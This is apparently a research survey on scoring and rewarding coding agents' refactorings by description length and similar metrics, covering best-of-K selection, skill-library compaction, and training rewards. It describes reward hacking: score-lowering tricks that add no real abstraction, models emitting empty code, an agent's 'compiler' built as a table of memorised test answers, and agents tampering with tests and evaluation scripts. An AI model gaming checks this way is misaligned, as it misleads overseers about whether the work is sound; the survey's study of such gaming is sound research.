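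If the new names are easy for language models to predict, these refactorings will often get better scores without removing any duplicates. The study's measures of design and implementation faults had a median change of zero per commit, which suggests that the code's structure changed little.

Among edits that changed both a function's interface and its contents, the median class lost about 15 lines. But this figure covers only the class that the agent refactored, and the removed lines may have moved to a new class, so the project as a whole may not have become shorter.

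Developers may also be responsible for the pattern, since they often decide which jobs to give an agent and may prefer to handle larger redesigns themselves. OpenAI's Codex produced 89% of the commits in the wider dataset, so the results are mainly about one product in 2025. *CodeTaste* is a useful second source because its agents had to choose their own changes when the instructions were vague. Those changes also tended to be much smaller than the developers' changes.

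### Short functions in redundant programs

AI functions are half as long as human ones, yet agents' programs contain twice as much redundant code. Both can be true partly because a program's length depends on how many functions it has as well as how long they are. If a person writes 20 functions of 13 lines, the program has 260 lines. If an agent writes functions half as long but needs 45 of them, because each feature has its own steps for reading, checking and printing data, the program has about 292 lines.

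The models in Improta and colleagues' study also couldn't share code between functions, because they wrote one function at a time from a short description and couldn't see the rest of the project. They had to keep parameters that their versions didn't use. The researchers' tool reported about 213,000 unused parameters in Qwen2.5-Coder's Python functions, compared with 27,000 in the human ones. These parameters were probably for cases that the human functions handled and the shorter versions left out.

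Many of the human functions had also been through years of bug fixes and new requirements, while the AI functions were first drafts. Agents' functions don't stay short after similar changes. Over the course of a *SlopCodeBench* problem, the average complexity of the most complex function rose from 27.5 to 69.

Comparing single functions makes AI code look more compact than it would be in use, and comparing new agent programs with long-maintained repositories may make it look worse than it is. A fairer comparison would give people and agents the same series of requirements, check both with the same tests, and calculate the description length of the whole program after each step. *SlopCodeBench* has suitable requirements and tests, but its human code comes from unrelated projects.

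## What happens when agents optimise description length or other code metrics

Most experiments so far used description length to measure finished code or to rank a few candidates. An agent trying to lower the score has more freedom, and some ways of lowering it have nothing to do with abstraction.

Optimisation pressure is lowest when researchers calculate the score only after the agent has finished. It is higher when they use the score to select the best of K outputs, higher still when the agent receives the score as feedback while editing, and highest when the score is a reinforcement-learning reward, because training then changes the model to produce more of whatever scored well.

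### Best-of-K selection

Researchers usually measure this pressure by how far selection moves a model's output from what it would otherwise have written. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of how much more likely selection makes each selected output. It is zero if selection changes nothing. For best-of-K selection the usual formula is

$$\log K - \frac{K-1}{K}$$

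This can be derived by ranking all the refactorings a model might write and assigning them positions *u* from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), so that a single sample is equally likely to land anywhere. The best of K samples lands below *u* only if all K do, which has probability *u*^K, so selection multiplies the probability of landing near *u* by K*u*^(K−1). The logarithm of that factor is log K + (K − 1) log *u*. Since log *u* averages −1/K for the best of K samples, the whole expression averages log K − (K − 1)/K.

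The divergence is a mild 1.20 nats with Librarian's eight candidates and 1.77 nats with the 15 candidates in the Hugging Face experiments, which is also mild. A training run that moved a model by 10 nats would produce the same divergence as choosing the best of about 60,000 candidates.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound, although many papers had treated it as exact. If a model has only two possible outputs and they are equally likely, the divergence is at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples the model draws. The formula is nearly exact when every output is improbable, which is normally true of a long refactoring. If no refactoring has a probability above one in a million, the error for eight candidates is at most about 0.0001 nats.

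These figures are for one selection, but Librarian makes ten when it refactors a collection of 30 programs three at a time, and their divergences can add up to about 12 nats. Later rewrites also start from a library that contains functions added by earlier selections, so a slight preference for some habit could build up. The programmers in the preference studies judged groups of three programs, where the divergence was only about 1.2 nats.

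### Compacting a web agent's library

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD*, used description length inside a loop that keeps making changes until the score stops falling. Their system, also called SCAFFOLD, operates websites through a browser. It saves procedures that worked as small programs called skills, such as `login(site, credentials)`, and a skill can call other skills. After every second round of practice, the system tries to reduce

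$$\text{total}(S) = \sum_{s \in S} |s| + \sum_{r \in R} \ell(r \mid S)$$

Here *S* is the library, |*s*| is the number of tokens in skill *s*, and *R* is the set of past runs that succeeded. The last term, ℓ(*r* | *S*), is the length of the shortest program of skills and basic actions, such as clicks, that reproduces run *r*. The formula is the two-part sum, but it uses plain lengths instead of a language model's probabilities, so an agent can't lower it by writing in a more predictable style.

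The system reduces the sum with three operations. It merges two skills if they leave a website in the same state in at least 90% of trials. It asks GPT-4o to write a shared skill for any sequence of three or more actions that appears in at least three skills. It removes skills that no successful run has used in the last two rounds, unless another skill calls them. It accepts a change only if the sum falls and the success rate on a separate set of tasks does not.

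After five rounds the library had 181 skills with compaction and about 470 without it. The share of skills used in at least two tasks was 64% with compaction and 21% without it. Success rates also improved slightly.

| Benchmark | With compaction, % | Without, % |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 42.7 | 39.6 |
| VisualWebArena | 36.3 | 33.8 |
| Online-Mind2Web, unseen websites | 43.5 | 40.0 |

This is the most direct evidence that an agent can optimise a description length repeatedly without harming its work. It doesn't show that the formula was responsible, because He and colleagues switched off the whole compaction step at once, including the check on separate tasks. Merging and pruning accounted for 76% of the removed skills, so a system that deleted duplicates and unused skills without calculating description length might have done about as well.

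The search also sometimes got stuck when only a larger reorganisation would have reduced the sum further. The researchers judged the library by the agent's success, not by asking people whether they could understand or change it.

### Description length as a training reward

As a next step, *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (Kovačič et al.) proposes generating collections of repositories, having an agent refactor them, and basing the agent's reward on how much it compresses the code. There appears to be no published experiment that trains an agent this way on code and then has people judge the result.

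The nearest experiment compresses an agent's actions. In *Skill Reuse as Compression in Agentic RL*, Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained agents on household tasks in a text-based world, a cooking game and arithmetic puzzles. Fixed rules turn each action into a label, such as EXPLORE or TAKE. The system looks for label sequences that recur in successful runs and collects them in a dictionary *C*, which it chooses by minimising another two-part code:

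$$\frac{1}{m}\left[\sum_{p \in C}\left(|p| \log_2 A + \log_2 M\right) + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \text{seg}(s_i, C)\,\log_2 |C|\right]$$

There are *m* successful runs and *A* different labels, and no sequence may be longer than *M* labels. The first sum is the description length of the sequences *p* in the dictionary. The second is the description length of the runs, where seg(*s*ᵢ, *C*) is the smallest number of dictionary entries that can be joined to form run *i*.

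A successful run then earns a reward of 1 − *λ* seg/*T*, where *T* is the maximum number of steps and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. A failed run earns 0. Suppose *T* is 20, *λ* is 0.5 and two successful runs each take eight actions. One consists of two four-action sequences that are already in the dictionary, so seg is 2 and the run earns 0.95. The other needs eight separate entries, so seg is 8 and it earns 0.80. A penalty on the number of actions would give both runs 0.80. Xu and colleagues prove that such a penalty is the special case in which the dictionary holds only single actions.

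Agents trained with this reward succeeded more often than agents trained on success alone or with a length penalty, on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of task. This is some evidence that reusable behaviour transfers. But people don't have to read or maintain a sequence of actions as they do code, and the fixed labels leave agents no room to game the reward through style or names.

An older experiment, *Generating refactored code accurately using reinforcement learning* (2024), did train a model to extract functions, but with a different reward. The reward is the sum of three terms, which score whether the code has valid syntax, whether it compiles, and whether the tool RefactoringMiner detects an extracted method (+1 if it does, −1 if not). An unnecessary extraction gets the same reward as a useful one, and none of the terms measures whether the code passes tests.

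Librarian's score is infinite when a test fails, so a training algorithm can't use it directly as a reward. The reward could instead be the fraction of description length saved, so that a refactoring with a ratio of 0.7 gets 0.3 and unchanged code gets 0. But if broken code also got 0, it would beat a correct refactoring with a ratio of 1.1, which gets −0.1. Broken code therefore has to get a lower reward than any working version the agent might write. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, recommends this kind of arrangement for executable code, in which correctness is a filter and only code that passes it gets secondary rewards.

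Many current training methods compare several attempts at the same task and reward those that score above the average. This would remove some of the bias described earlier, since every attempt benefits from having a library in the scoring model's context, but differences in style between attempts would still affect their scores. If the more conventional of two equally good refactorings scores better each time, training will gradually make the agent's code more conventional.

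### Five ways to lower the same score

The following example shows how much an agent could gain without improving the abstractions. Suppose ten programs each contain the same 40-token block and 60 other tokens. As before, a new token takes 1 nat, a token copied from the context takes 0.05, a function definition adds 8 nats and a call takes 6. The scoring model reads the library as one text, then reads each program with the library as context.

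The last column uses a stricter method. It scores each library function separately and shows the scoring model only the functions' names and parameters before each program.

| Change | Library | Programs | Total | Stricter total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Extract the shared block and call it | 48 | 660 | 708 | 708 |
| Add the same function but never call it | 48 | 620 | 668 | 1,048 |
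| Move every program whole into the library | 738 | 60 | 798 | 1,140 |
| Delete 12 untested tokens from each program | 0 | 880 | 880 | 880 |
| Rewrite in a style that is 10% more predictable | 0 | 900 | 900 | 900 |

Only the extraction in the second row improves the factorisation, but it doesn't get the best ordinary score. Adding the unused function scores better, because each program's own copy of the block then takes only 2 nats, less than a call takes. It also leaves a maintainer with eleven copies of the block instead of ten. Claude Code did something close to this in 2025 when it wrote library functions that went unused, even though it wasn't rewarded for doing so.

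Moving whole programs into the library also looks like a 20% improvement, even though it produces ten functions like `order_total`, each with one caller. Because the library is a single text, nine of its ten copies of the block add very little to the description length.

The deleted tokens might be checks for bad input that no test includes. The rewritten style might just use conventional names and layout. A 10% change is realistic, since Sonnet 4's code had about 8% lower surprise per token than codex-mini's nearly unchanged versions.

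### Remedies and their limits

The stricter method removes the reward for the unused function and for moving whole programs, but it has drawbacks. A scoring model that isn't given what a function does is worse at predicting when a program will call it, so good but unfamiliar functions will score poorly. Methods of one class belong together, and scoring them separately penalises repetition that a reader would hardly notice. An agent could also put priming text into long names and parameter lists.

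A simpler defence against moving whole programs is to require evidence of reuse. SCAFFOLD proposes a skill only if at least two successful runs support the same pattern of parameters. Without that rule, its success rate on WebArena fell from 42.7% to 38.1%. For code, the same rule would reject useful functions with one caller, such as `compute_complement` in the published xor example. An agent that controls the programs could also get around the rule by adding a second caller. Testing the library on programs that the agent hasn't seen would be harder to get around, but somebody has to supply those programs, and they become less useful as a test if the same ones are used repeatedly to guide selection.

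Detecting deleted behaviour requires more checks than the visible tests. In refactoring, the original program provides the expected outputs, so a tester can run both versions on thousands of random inputs and compare the results. Random inputs may still miss the rare case that the deleted lines handled, and the comparison will also flag a difference when the new version fixes a bug.

*SkillZip* (Bai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) takes another approach to shortening the written instructions that agents accumulate from experience. These instructions often repeat a rule, such as "never overwrite the source file", in several places. A language model first lists every requirement, including when a rule applies, the order of steps, the arguments each tool needs and the fields of the output. SkillZip then looks for the shortest version that still covers the whole list, and copies word for word any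 passage it can't interpret. A rule that appears only once therefore survives even if no test would trigger it.

Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee covers only what the model listed. A version for source code would need an inventory of branches, error checks and special cases. It would also preserve checks that are no longer needed, which good refactoring would remove.

Style is the hardest to deal with. A restyled baseline and several scoring models can expose its effect on the score of a finished refactoring, as described earlier. But during training, an agent may learn a style that all the scoring models predict well, since the models learned from much of the same public code. Changing the scoring models from time to time would help, but it would make scores from different periods hard to compare.

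Alibaba's Qwen team argues in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that no fixed reward stays effective as an agent improves, so developers have to keep updating it. For description length, that would mean asking programmers at several points in training whether they still prefer the code with the lower score.

### Agents that could see their CodeHealth score

Experiments with other metrics give some idea of what optimisation does in practice. In the largest, Hagatulah and colleagues had an agent refactor each of 24,620 competition solutions twice, once using only its own judgment and once with the option to request CodeHealth reports as often as it liked. The agent ran on Qwen3-Coder, an open model with 30 billion parameters, and couldn't see the tests.

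| Share of runs, % | C++ | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score improved, without reports | 30.6 | 46.9 | 43.0 |
| Score improved, with reports | 69.6 | 81.8 | 77.2 |
| Tests passed, without reports | 62.1 | 77.2 | 82.4 |
| Tests passed, with reports | 59.8 | 68.6 | 78.7 |
| Both, without reports | 17.6 | 33.6 | 34.4 |
| Both, with reports | 42.8 | 54.8 | 60.3 |

The reports raised the share of improved scores by 34 to 39 percentage points and lowered the share of passing programs by 2.3 to 8.6 percentage points. The net effect was still clearly positive by these measures. But in Java, a third of the runs that improved the score ended with a program that failed its tests, which Librarian's test gate would have rejected.

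The reports also changed the kinds of edits the agent made. In Java, renaming variables made up 41% of its edits without reports. Moving code into a new method rose from 6% of edits to 45% when the agent had reports, and the number of such extractions roughly tripled even though the total number of edits fell by more than half. RefactoringMiner detected these operations independently of CodeHealth, so the agent was doing more than making cosmetic changes to raise its CodeHealth score.

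Some of the new structure was poor. By CodeHealth's count, the Java programs had 1,080 functions or constructors with too many parameters before refactoring, about 2,800 after refactoring without reports, and 4,825 after refactoring with them. When the agent split a long method, it passed the variables between the new methods instead of grouping them into an object. CodeHealth penalises long parameter lists, but the shorter methods raised the score more than the longer lists lowered it.

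Minimising description length would probably not have led to this particular mistake. Under the earlier token count, each parameter adds two tokens to the definition and two to every call, so six parameters on a function called once add 24 tokens to its ordinary overhead. An agent that minimised description length would have less reason to split a long method unless the pieces were useful elsewhere. It might make the opposite mistake and leave a long method intact, or add flags to an existing function. As in the experiment, it could probably still improve the total while making one part much worse.

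CodeHealth was both the guide and the main measure of success. Hagatulah and colleagues acknowledge this limit and describe their results as improvements in that metric, not as proof of better maintainability. An experiment with description length would need to measure a separate outcome, such as the effort needed to make a later change.

The agents were also under less pressure to raise the score than they would be in training. In one of the seven session logs the researchers read, a Java file already scored 9.68 out of 10, and several rewrites failed to improve it. The agent concluded that the remaining fault was inherent to the problem and stopped. An agent trained on the score might not stop there, because training would reward any trick that gained the last 0.32 points and make the agent more likely to use it again.

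### Rewards for quality alone

*Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained models on a quality metric. Its system, REAL, runs an automatic checker on each program and gives a quality reward of 1 if the checker finds no faults and 0 otherwise. In early experiments with this reward alone, the model learned to produce empty code or only comments, which contain no faults.

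They therefore combined it with the share of tests passed:

$$r = \alpha\, r_{\text{quality}} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{function}}$$

Code that doesn't run gets −1. The table shows the share of programming problems on which the code passed all the tests, passed the checker, or passed both. For these problems the checker was MyPy, which looks for missing or inconsistent type information in Python.

| Model and reward | Tests, % | Checker, % | Both, % |
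|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, before training | 19.7 | 21.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.5B, quality only | 4.4 | 99.8 | 4.4 |
| 0.5B, combined | 30.6 | 95.6 | 29.1 |
| 7B, before training | 59.0 | 15.8 | 10.8 |
| 7B, quality only | 56.5 | 94.4 | 54.1 |
| 7B, combined | 66.7 | 92.3 | 62.0 |

The smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) almost stopped solving problems when only code quality counted, while the 7-billion-parameter model lost very little of its ability to solve them. For a model that can already write working code, adding type information may be an easy way to satisfy MyPy without abandoning the task.

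Description length on its own would fail in the same way as REAL's first reward, because the shortest program is an empty one. It might be the more dangerous reward, because deleting more code can't improve the MyPy result once the faults are gone, whereas every further deleted token lowers the description length.

A combined sum doesn't fully solve the problem either. With *α* at one half, an empty file that runs scores 0.5, the same as a program that passes every test but lacks one type annotation. With a test gate, the empty file would score lower than any working program, as long as it failed at least one test.

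When tests were the only reward, the share of the 7B model's programs for database tasks without a detected security flaw fell from 88% to 6%. With the combined reward, it reached 100%. A quality term in the reward can therefore protect a property of the code that tests miss. A description length term might similarly discourage repeated code, but REAL's checkers didn't cover repetition or how programs share functions.

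### What a review of 628 studies found

*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviews 628 studies of ways to improve the quality of model-written code and concludes that optimising a single automatic quality signal invites gaming. Its examples include fixes that satisfy a checker but not human reviewers, and trained models that write trivial code. Only 70 of the studies measured any aspect of quality other than the one they targeted, so few could have detected side effects.

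Kadam also compared ten techniques on four models, giving each technique the same number of model calls. Best-of-K selection ranked candidates largely by a code checker's results. It matched or beat special prompts, planning, self-revision, a reviewing agent and retrieval in at least 13 of 16 comparisons, even on measures that the ranking didn't use. A loop that repeatedly showed the model a checker's complaints about its code beat best-of-K selection only on the number of complaints, and a language model acting as judge rated the loop's code lower with every model tested.

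This pattern supports the order of uses given at the start, because mild selection by a metric also improved other aspects of the code, while repeated feedback mostly improved the metric. The judge's opinion is imperfect evidence, since such judges have preferences about style and length. A checker that counts individual faults also differs from description length, which depends on every token in the program.

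Even mild selection sometimes reduced correctness. With both models from Google's Gemma family, the programs chosen by best-of-K selection passed fewer hidden tests on the HumanEval+ benchmark as the number of samples grew. This effect may be specific to HumanEval+, which the models had probably seen in training. On contest problems published after the models' training data ended, no technique detectably changed correctness.

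In a further test of 66 techniques, 51 improved their target compared with a single attempt, but only one clearly beat best-of-K selection, and that one result could easily be luck. These results suggest that an agent trained or guided by description length should have to beat a best-of-K system with the same budget, on a measure other than description length.

### The gap between visible and hidden tests

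When an agent is rewarded for compressing code, the reward depends on tests to stop it from deleting features the program needs. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how reliable that protection is when agents build large programs. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. The agent can run the visible tests, which check individual features, as often as it likes. Hidden tests then combine the same features, as a user would. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test would do both in one query.

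Nearly every agent scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests were much lower, by about 43 to 48 percentage points for Claude Code. This gap grew with program size. Its 90th percentile across runs rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. However, size explained only about a fifth of the variation in the gap.

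More search didn't close the gap. In several settings the worst cases got worse as the agent took more steps, apparently because it kept adding fixes for single features without repairing the shared design. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", which seems too strong, since an honest programmer can also write features that work separately and fail together. The term does fit some runs, including one in which the agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs.

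Refactoring should be safer than building from scratch, because the agent starts with a program whose features already work together. But a reward for shorter description length would encourage the agent to delete code that the visible tests miss, an incentive SpecBench's agents didn't have. The reward might discourage a long table of memorised answers, but even a 2,900-line table can be shorter than a real compiler, and a program that prints one fixed answer, such as `print(12)`, is even shorter.

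Agents can also tamper with the checks directly. The Qwen team examined runs in which its model tried to fix bugs in existing projects, and found tampering with the tests in 3.7% of them and with the evaluation scripts in 8.3%. These runs succeeded less often than average, so the tampering wasn't helping yet. Looking up the original fix helped, and runs that did so succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall.

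The team then filtered out tasks with unreliable tests and monitored each run for such behaviour during training. Across three versions of a bug-fixing benchmark, the share of tasks that agents solved by cheating fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share they solved without cheating rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. Similar monitoring could catch an agent that edits its tests or the program that calculates its description length. It would be less useful against an agent that deletes an untested check or drifts towards the style that scores best under the scoring model, because these changes look like ordinary refactoring.
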